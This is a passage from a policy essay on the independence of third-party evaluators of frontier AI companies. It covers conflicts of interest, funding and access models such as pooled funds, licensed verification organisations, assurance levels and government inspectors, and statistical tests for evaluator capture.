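Even full disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to go easy on a company they hope to work for. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and the company would pay them four times as much. If an adverse report cut their chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, it would cost them an expected $60,000 in the first year alone. Under the American accountants' code of conduct, an auditor who discusses a job with a client must tell their firm and leave the audit until the job is no longer a possibility. AI evaluators could easily adopt the same rule,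 since a person can postpone job talks until an assessment ends.

Past work raises a different worry because evaluators may be judging something they helped to make. A co-author of Transluce's mental-health report, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI also lists him as a contributor to the model's system card, published in August 2024. The AEF-1 question about simultaneous work would not reveal these earlier ties, but a rule requiring disclosure of work from the past four years would. Readers could then consider whether his earlier work overlapped with what the report examined.

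### Goodfire and the competitors' money

Section 2.2 prohibits control of an evaluator by the company it rates but not by that company's competitors. In theory, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Section 2.4(3) would require disclosure of an equity stake, but the evaluation could still go ahead.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has the stake or has any control over Goodfire. A small stake might not affect Goodfire's work. Still, OpenAI has reason to ask whether its secrets could reach Anthropic through Goodfire, and readers have reason to ask whether Anthropic would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

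OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire would create the opposite incentive, because Goodfire's owners could hope for a better offer if its work pleased OpenAI's managers. Anthropic, if it is still a shareholder, would share in the proceeds. Outsiders can't tell how strong either tie is, so they can't assume the two cancel out. A prospective buyer doesn't yet control the evaluator or employ its staff, so neither Section 2.2 nor the employment question covers acquisition talks. An evaluator could close that gap by agreeing not to sell itself to a company for, say, two years after assessing it.

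The letter is stricter than AEF-1, since it says embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed" by frontier AI companies in general. But it doesn't say whether a minority stake counts as ownership, and it doesn't address investors shared by a company and its evaluator. In October, Anthropic said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Google and Amazon have invested in both, so Anthropic would share two investors with its evaluator.

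### Marriage, relatives and friends

AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. Bak-Coleman thinks this is too narrow and imagines a man who gives his shares to his sister and then evaluates the company that issued them.

For shareholdings, the standard covers a fairly typical set of relatives. The same three categories make up an auditor's "immediate family" under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules. ETR, a US health organisation, wrote its *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* to meet federal research rules. That policy similarly covers spouses, domestic partners and dependent children, but it includes their consulting fees and patents as well as their shares. The Commission also uses a wider group of relatives for some purposes. For example, an auditor can't work on a client's audit if a parent, sibling or adult child has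 a role overseeing the client's financial reporting, such as a seat on its board.

A rule about roles, rather than shares, would affect the METR investigator who is married to Paul Christiano. Two weeks after METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face break-in, Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That is relevant, but board appointments usually follow weeks of discussion, and readers need to know when those discussions began and whether the investigator knew about them.

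Christiano's committee oversees safety at OpenAI, and METR is now one of the company's assessors. The investigator should not take part in assessing work that a spouse oversees, even though Christiano is unlikely to press for a lenient report. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Recusing the investigator would be enough, and METR could continue as an assessor.

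Friendship is harder to define. Gyges thinks METR's social ties would probably disqualify an accountant, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. An outside review would be more convincing than METR's own account, and the firm could confirm that METR had handled a relationship properly without publishing details of anyone's private life.

### Future access and donors' shares

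Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is right, but a stricter conflict policy couldn't either. Every evaluator that works inside AI companies wants future access, so a recusal rule would leave nobody to do the work. The Forum's letter comes closer to addressing the problem with its condition on retaliation, but the protections it names cover only lawsuits and lost funding, so the access agreement has to protect evaluators against losing access.

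His objection about donors is easier to act on. He argues that an evaluator's donors may have stakes in AI companies that the evaluator doesn't have to disclose. METR refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier companies, and Transluce discloses employees' gifts, but neither policy would necessarily cover an outside investor or a former employee who kept their shares.

Indirect funding makes conflicts of interest harder to trace. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. He suspects that the money was always meant for METR but says he can't prove it. Coefficient Giving has its own AI investments and has promised some of the future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future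 equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). An evaluator that asks its main donors about their shares should therefore also ask where the money for a large grant originally came from.

### METR's "reasonable person" test

No list can cover every tie, so METR's policy adds a general test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this record would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it removes or reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

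The test is close to the definition of independence in appearance, and it would cover job talks, acquisition talks and a spouse's board seat. Staff applying it must also consider what a person did, which matters because someone who drafts the conclusions has more chance to soften them than someone who checks the charts.

Its weakness is that METR answers the question itself. People who know that a colleague is honest may find it hard to imagine how the tie looks to a stranger. In the case of the job talks at Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No", but many reasonable readers would still trust the assessment a little less. METR could give the written details to a few people with no links to the field and publish their answers.

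### What other rulebooks ask

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the rules of the scientific journal *PNAS*, two American cardiology societies that write treatment guidelines, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose policy takes up about a page. Among charitable funders close to the AI safety field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set out what its grant investigators must disclose, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, published a draft policy in *Request for Feedback*.

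| Rulebook | People covered | Ties covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Authors of medical papers | Relevant relationships in the past 36 months | Disclosure |
| *PNAS* | Authors of scientific papers | Competing interests in the past 48 months | Disclosure |
| Cardiology societies | Members of guideline panels | Companies with an affected product or a competing one | May discuss but not vote |
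| Open Philanthropy | Staff who investigate grants | Relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors | Disclosure, with a yearly update |
| Long-Term Future Fund (draft) | Members who decide on grants | A romantic relationship that is current or ended within a year | Recusal |

The funders' rules are informative because the funders belong to the same small community as many evaluators. Open Philanthropy asked its staff about close friends and former employers, so asking evaluators the same questions is evidently practical. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately kept recusals few and compensated with wide disclosure, but it still required recusal in cases involving a recent partner.

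The cardiologists' rule suits AI evaluation better than the journals' rules, because a guideline, like a safety assessment before a release, may directly decide what happens next. A journal article is one contribution to a debate, and other scientists can challenge it.

### When expertise is scarce

Evaluators' defenders reply that few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and that most of those who do learned at AI companies or alongside their employees. They are right about the shortage. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees, only a fraction of whom evaluate models. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI company could leave evaluators unable to tell when a company's explanation made no sense.

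*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply other companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, when a member had audited the same factory before, and when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit. The study was not an experiment, and some factories may have improved between visits, but the results suggest that AI evaluators should keep experienced staff and avoid sending the same people to the same company every time.

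The shortage of experts justifies accepting ties that a person can't undo, such as a job they left three years ago, as long as readers know about them. It isn't a reason to accept ties that the person could end, since an expert can sell shares, postpone talks about a job or evaluate a different company's model without losing any expertise.

If the only suitable expert has a serious conflict, the evaluator can follow the cardiologists' approach. The expert explains how the training system works and which tests might give misleading results, and colleagues without the conflict choose the tests and write the conclusions. An evaluator with no such colleagues should bring in outsiders who don't have the conflict or turn down the assessment.

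## Choosing an institutional design

A conflict-of-interest policy needs someone with the power to enforce it. METR can take its own staff off an assessment, but it can't make Anthropic hand over a document or stop Anthropic from choosing a different evaluator next year. Whether anyone can do either depends on who appoints the evaluator, who pays it, who gives it access and who can dismiss it.

By late 2026 there were six main designs for dividing up these powers. They range from the company keeping almost all the powers to a government doing the testing itself. A country can use several designs at once.

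### Voluntary private evaluators

Under the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, the company picks the evaluator, grants it access, often pays it and can end the relationship. When an evaluator such as METR refuses company money, donors decide its budget instead, but the company keeps the other powers.

The great advantage of voluntary evaluation is speed. METR's access to Anthropic began within five weeks of the company's pledge. California's governor signed two AI auditing laws in the same week as the pledge, but the state has until January 2028 just to publish its criteria for evaluators. There is also some evidence that voluntary evaluators can publish unwelcome findings. METR, for example, published criticism of Anthropic's August risk report.

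Under a voluntary system, nobody can make a company such as DeepSeek bring in outside testers, so the system is least useful for the companies that outsiders know least about. It probably examines careful companies more than careless ones, so even many reassuring reports may be weak evidence about the industry as a whole. A company can also take part while it needs good publicity and stop once the public has lost interest.

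### A pooled fund

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this history to argue that AI companies should jointly pay for inspection before a disaster forces them to.

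One proposal is an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose the evaluators, pay them and move them to a different company after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the biggest spenders. The best evidence for paying evaluators this way is the Gujarat experiment, in which central payment was one part of a package that made pollution audits more accurate.

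Companies could lobby the levy down. At 0.05%, a company with $19 billion of capital spending would contribute $9.5 million. If the industry bargained the rate down to 0.01%, it would contribute $1.9 million, and the fund would still exist and look independent. Koivula and Tlaie answer that a percentage levy automatically raises more money as companies spend more. This keeps the fund growing with the industry even if nobody updates the rate, but it doesn't prevent a deliberate cut. A levy on capital spending would also undercharge a company that rents its computers from a cloud provider, so total spending on computing would be a better base.

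The other gap is access. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have enough access, but a private fund can't compel a member company to open its records, and a company that dislikes its evaluator can leave the fund.

Demis Hassabis proposed something similar in July 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA and a federal agency supervises it, so it resembles the ESRB with a government regulator above it. Under his proposal, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

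In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) think this design could work but see several weaknesses. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time and draw the board away from the public's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would allow only non-industry money to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. They would also combine funding and access in multi-year agreements so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

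As of September 2026, no pooled fund was paying frontier evaluators. Anthropic had called for either a pooled fund or government funding in a policy framework quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

### Licensed verification organisations

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private evaluator that a government has approved. The idea's main promoter is Fathom, an American nonprofit. In Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, the government sets safety goals, expert IVOs work out how to measure them, and AI companies can volunteer for certification. The company would normally choose and pay its IVO, but the government could withdraw the IVO's approval.

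California adopted a cautious version. Its lawmakers had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits, and the committee's analysis lists several bills that lost their audit requirements. Trade associations had objected that AI auditors had no common standards or professional discipline. The new laws are meant to establish both before anyone is required to buy an audit.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the first law. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, including for conflicts of interest. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but a company that does may pay it market rates, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. Each year, the IVO must report changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature.

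An earlier draft of the law would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every field in which companies use AI. The final law replaced the commission with working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These members bring useful knowledge, but including the engineers also gives AI companies a say in how the state picks the evaluators they will hire.

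The companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared a patchwork of rules. In July, Illinois made yearly outside audits compulsory for major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Virginia instead told a legislative commission to study licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

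The strongest version is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives of both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks are good enough.

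The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company could redact the public version, but only for listed reasons, and it would have to describe and justify what it removed. A Commerce official could read the full report and rule on whether a redaction was too broad. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

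These terms would have settled several of the disputes over METR's work at Anthropic. But Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January.

### Competing for clients

The bill still lets a developer choose its IVO and switch to another. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so losing a single client could ruin one. IVOs may therefore compete for clients by being lenient.

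The bill's central standard makes this easier, because a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO that expects AI to cure several diseases could honestly accept a much larger risk than one that doesn't, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic IVO.

Fathom replies that evaluators need oversight too. In its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN accepts that "pay-for-play" always looks partial, and argues that accreditors must therefore oversee audit firms and enforce the rules. The FRONTIER Act would provide such oversight by letting the Commerce Department revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

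The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO from leniency only if the department is likely to notice. Suppose a reputation for leniency brings an IVO an extra $6 million a year and its licence is worth $60 million. Leniency stops being profitable once the yearly chance of losing the licence passes 10%. If the department waits for a disaster, the chance might be only 1%, and leniency would be profitable. The bill lets the department order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Using that power regularly could raise the chance well above 10%, but the department would need enough staff and money to do so.

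### Legal protection

Under Fathom's original offer, a company certified in an area such as children's safety would get some protection from lawsuits (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The objection is that a weak certificate would then both mislead the public and make it harder for injured people to sue. The company would also have another reason to look for the easiest certificate.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom replied that certified companies would have to meet a higher standard than the industry norm, so the system would carry less risk overall. That is a fair exchange if the certificate is hard to get. Nobody could know how hard it was to get until IVOs had been working for some years, and certified companies would already have the protection by then.

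California's legislators left the protection out of SB 813. Under the bill, a court may consider that a company passed an audit, but passing does not decide the case.

The FRONTIER Act protects the evaluators instead. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would need unusually strong proof. Fathom makes a reasonable case for some protection, since few firms will enter a business in which one missed fault could bankrupt them. But the Act would also protect an IVO that was merely careless, leaving only the government to punish carelessness. A cap on damages would leave injured people some remedy without making the business uninsurable.

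The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that poor assessment rules could protect AI companies more than people, and it gives a 2021 New York City law as an example of a weak rule. The law requires audits of automated hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the required audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer that finds bias can therefore avoid publishing it by concluding that the law doesn't apply. An AI audit law should let someone other than the company decide whether the company is covered.

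The companies' support for these laws is harder to interpret. OpenAI supported both California laws, and it backs the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois law. A company may support an audit law because it thinks audits are needed, wants its rivals bound by the same rules, or expects the audits to be easy. Its public endorsement doesn't show which reason applies, so the amendments it asked for in private would be better evidence.

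### Audits with stated levels of assurance

Readers often can't tell how hard an evaluator looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator may see. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

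| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; questions put to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; differences between paperwork and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
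| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
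| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be ready during 2027 if investment began quickly.

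At the framework's two lower levels, the company can still hire and pay the auditor, with standard contract terms to discourage it from shopping for a favorable one. From AAL-3 up, someone else must pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 uses several separately chosen teams and probably needs government involvement. Requiring more independence as the stakes rise is sensible, but it leaves today's audits at the levels where the company has the most influence.

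METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how hard it is to assign a level. METR's interviews and access to internal records fit AAL-2, but its limited access to models and its focus on a single question do not, so it would be inaccurate to describe Anthropic as having passed an AAL-2 audit.

That kind of misuse is the framework's most likely failure. A high level means the auditor examined the company thoroughly, not that the company is safe. An AAL-3 audit could conclude that the company's safeguards are terrible, and an advertisement that mentioned only the level would hide that conclusion. An auditor should therefore insist that the company publish the level and the conclusion together.

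One useful rule in the paper is that when a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. Financial auditors do much the same when they refuse to give a clean opinion on accounts they couldn't check. A voluntary evaluator could adopt this rule without waiting for a law.

Auditors can't examine decisions that nobody wrote down. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless decisions are recorded when they are made. An auditor who asks in December why a company skipped a test in March needs the record from March, because an explanation given in December may be an excuse someone thought of later.

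### The overseer of American auditors

Someone also has to check that an auditor who claims AAL-2 did the work that level requires. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse.

American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but they also pay a compulsory levy that funds most of the work of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members, can remove them and approves the board's budget. The PCAOB inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in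 2024. They concentrate on risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

Some of the best evidence for inspecting auditors comes from countries that blocked inspections. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

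China was one of the countries that kept inspectors out, until Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors gained access in 2022 and found serious shortcomings in seven of the first eight audits they examined. Years of negotiation had achieved much less than this threat. AI evaluators cannot rely on a similar threat unless a law creates one.

Auditors can also compromise their inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired helped senior people at the firm obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. A rule barring audit firms from hiring inspectors for a few years after they leave the PCAOB would have made the scheme harder.

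The PCAOB's recent history shows that a compulsory levy doesn't protect a regulator from political pressure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The plan failed only because the Senate's rules did not allow it in a budget bill. The PCAOB's chair left that July, and the SEC approved a 2026 budget for it about 9% smaller than the year before. Defenders of the cuts could point to duplication with the SEC, but a levy for AI evaluators should still have a minimum amount set in law, so that officials can't reduce it without a vote of the legislature.

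### Government institutes

Ministers or officials appoint and can dismiss the leaders of government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund the institutes, but AI companies still decide whether to give them access.

The British and American institutes can do some work that few private evaluators can, because governments hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which is good evidence that public bodies can attract people with the necessary skills. But access has been uneven. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big developers had not yet let the British institute test models before release, although they had promised to five months earlier.

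Governments can also use an institute for their own purposes. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when new governments replaced it with words closer to their own priorities. The reported White House request for informal reports from CAISI's staff is more worrying than the new names, which prove little. A government that wants its country's companies to win may dislike an alarming finding as much as the companies do.

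Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body testing unreleased models will discover information that spies want, and that the government may keep its findings secret. They propose agreeing in advance on three kinds of output: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Without such an agreement, officials could classify a result just because it was embarrassing.

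Supporters of public institutes answer that a law can fix both problems by giving the institute a right of entry and its director a fixed term. American nuclear regulation offers a practical example of a right of entry.

### Nuclear resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, usually at least two. They are federal employees who work at the plant full time, and the agency generally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the agency's costs, but Congress sets the agency's budget, and an owner can't dismiss an inspector or choose a friendlier one.

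Under nuclear regulations, these inspectors have "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees, once they have passed the normal security and safety checks. The plant's owner must give them a free office. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. AI companies promised employee-like access in 2026, but nuclear plants must provide it by law. An OpenAI assessor with a list of approved contacts has much less freedom than an inspector who can enter the control room at night.

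Resident inspectors can still miss things. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years while the acid did this damage. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, partly to spare it the cost. The agency had begun to give too much weight to the company's problems, a failure that neither payment nor access explains.

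Political independence is fragile here too. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners without giving a cause.

The method would need adapting for AI. An AI company's models run in data centres around the world, not at a single site like a reactor, so an inspector would need accounts on the company's systems more than a desk in its offices. Pay is another obstacle, because AI companies can offer a good inspector several times a government salary. But few companies build frontier models, so the scheme would need few inspectors. Even at $1 million per inspector, including support and computing, two inspectors at each of six companies would cost $12 million a year.

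### The European duty to bring in outsiders

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making evaluation compulsory. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show they comply with the Act.

A company that has signed must bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially or operationally, though the company still selects them. It can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Both exceptions make sense, and the first avoids wasting scarce experts on repeating every test for a trivial update. But a company could abuse the second by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept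 and then reporting that its search had failed, so the European Commission should ask to see the terms.

The Commission's own powers are stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't dismiss those experts. The system is too new for there to be much evidence of how well it works.

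The Code's coverage is also uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can try to show its compliance in another way.

### How the designs compare

The table shows how far each design removes the four levers from the rated company's control, where 0 means hardly at all, 1 means partly and 2 means mostly. The legitimacy score concerns who decides which evaluators' verdicts count. A design scores well on endorsement if the evaluator would keep its work and standing after the company stopped recommending it. The scores are judgements and depend on the details of each version of a design.

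| Design | Legitimacy | Funding | Access | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary private evaluators | 0 | 0, or 1 if they refuse company money | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled fund | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IVOs under California's SB 813 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AAL-2 audit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AAL-3 audit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Government institute with voluntary access | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
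| Government inspectors with legal access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EU Act and Code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because an evaluator without access gains little from a secure budget. The scores also leave out evaluators' skill and political interference. Government inspectors score best on all four levers because the scores cover only the company's influence. A government that controls the inspectors can do as much harm as a company that pays them.

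### A worked choice

A small state might have three frontier developers doing business there and only two people in its legislature who understand AI. Such a state could not judge whether an IVO's methods were any good, so it should not issue its own certificates or attach legal protection to anyone else's. It could still require a yearly outside audit, as Illinois does, and accept only auditors that a better-equipped government or professional body had approved.

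The state could then choose and pay the auditors instead of leaving this to the developers, since neither task requires technical knowledge. An official would draw each auditor by lot from the approved auditors with the right skills, and the developers would pay the state. At AAL-2 prices, three audits would cost about $3 million. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $600,000, and running the scheme another $400,000. Each developer would owe about $1.3 million a year, which is less than 0.3% of revenue for a company at Illinois' $500 million revenue threshold. The attorney general would receive the full reports, because a developer could otherwise redact the worst findings before any official read them.

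A country whose public institute can already test models well would waste money by hiring private auditors to run the same tests. The institute lacks a right of access to the companies, so the legislature should give it legal authority to examine internal models and records, interview staff, and post inspectors at the largest companies, rotating them every few years. The institute could hire private specialists for skills it lacked, as long as it chose and paid them itself.

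This legislature should worry more about its own government. It could appoint the director for a fixed term that doesn't end with an election, set the budget for several years at a time and require publication by a fixed date. A committee with opposition members should see the unredacted reports, so that a minister couldn't suppress them. The legislature should also keep at least one private evaluator, paid from a separate levy and with the same right of entry. If a later government told the institute to be lenient with a national champion, an evaluator it didn't control could still inspect the company on site.

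## Testing a working evaluator for capture

An evaluator's ties are a poor guide to whether it has been captured. The federal inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant took no money from its owner, but their agency still gave too much weight to the owner's costs. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score even though SaferAI's main funder had invested in the company. Once an evaluator has been publishing for a year or two, outsiders can look for capture in its work. Several tests can help, but each can give a false alarm, and most need records that AI evaluators rarely publish.

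### Repeating a random sample

The most direct test is the back-check, which the Gujarat researchers used on pollution audits. Suppose an evaluator publishes 20 reports in a year and 4 of them are falsely favourable. A second evaluator repeats 5, chosen at random. The chance that all five come from the 16 sound reports is

(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16) ≈ 0.28

so the chance of picking at least one false report is about 72%. The second test may also miss the fault, so the table includes one that recognises a false report only 70% of the time.

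| Reports repeated | Chance of catching at least one with a perfect second test | Chance if the second test recognises 70% of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 26% |
| 5 | 72% | 56% |
| 10 | 96% | 84% |

With five repeats and the weaker test, an evaluator that was wrong in a fifth of its reports would still get a clean result 44% of the time. A second test can also contradict a sound report. If it does so 10% of the time, five repeats of sound work will produce at least one disagreement 41% of the time. A single disagreement is therefore a reason to find out which evaluator was right.

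The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance of eight disagreements all favouring it would be 1 in 256. An unskilled evaluator could produce the same pattern, so the second evaluator should also repeat some tests on which the company wants a high score.

Someone other than the first evaluator should draw the sample, after the reports are finished. The second evaluator needs the same access and model version as the first. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. Anyone who repeated those tests on the public model would be testing a slightly different version.

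The Institute found no independent review of the company's own dangerous-capability tests for any of the nine flagship models it examined. Outsiders also cannot repeat METR's work at Anthropic from its heavily redacted report.

### Results just inside the limit

In Gujarat, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when 59% actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. An outsider can look for this pattern without repeating any measurements, by counting the results just above and just below the pass mark.

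If each result close to the pass mark is equally likely to fall on either side, chance alone would produce 30 or more passes out of 40 about once in 900 times. It would produce 9 or more passes out of 12, the same proportion, about 7% of the time. The test therefore needs dozens of results near a numerical threshold.

A cluster of barely passing results also needs a follow-up check, because a company may work on its safeguards until they just pass and then stop. That would produce a cluster even if the evaluator reported honestly. The Gujarat back-checks ruled out that explanation by showing that true pollution was higher than the auditors had reported.

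AI evaluators can seldom be tested this way because, as the Institute's reviewers complained, companies' danger thresholds are rarely numerical. Anthropic does use one numerical threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one of the indicators behind Anthropic's August report. That is very close to the threshold, but a single figure can't show a cluster, and this one came from the company's data, not from a series of evaluators' verdicts.

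### Companies that pay and companies that don't

Outsiders could test whether an evaluator favors companies that pay it by repeating the film-ratings study with AI products of similar quality. However, Common Sense Media's four ratings are far too few for this test.

Another approach is to compare paid and unpaid evaluators of the same model. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or the security firm Irregular. Irregular and both government institutes tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, while SecureBio and the American institute tested its biological ones. A reader with the full reports could check whether the evaluators with financial ties were more lenient about the same abilities.

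The public can't make that comparison, because system cards contain only excerpts and, according to OpenAI, some evaluators, including the government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private. One model would also be a very small sample. The Institute couldn't establish whether the evaluators of Claude and Meta's Muse Spark had financial ties to the developers.

### Did a finding change anything?

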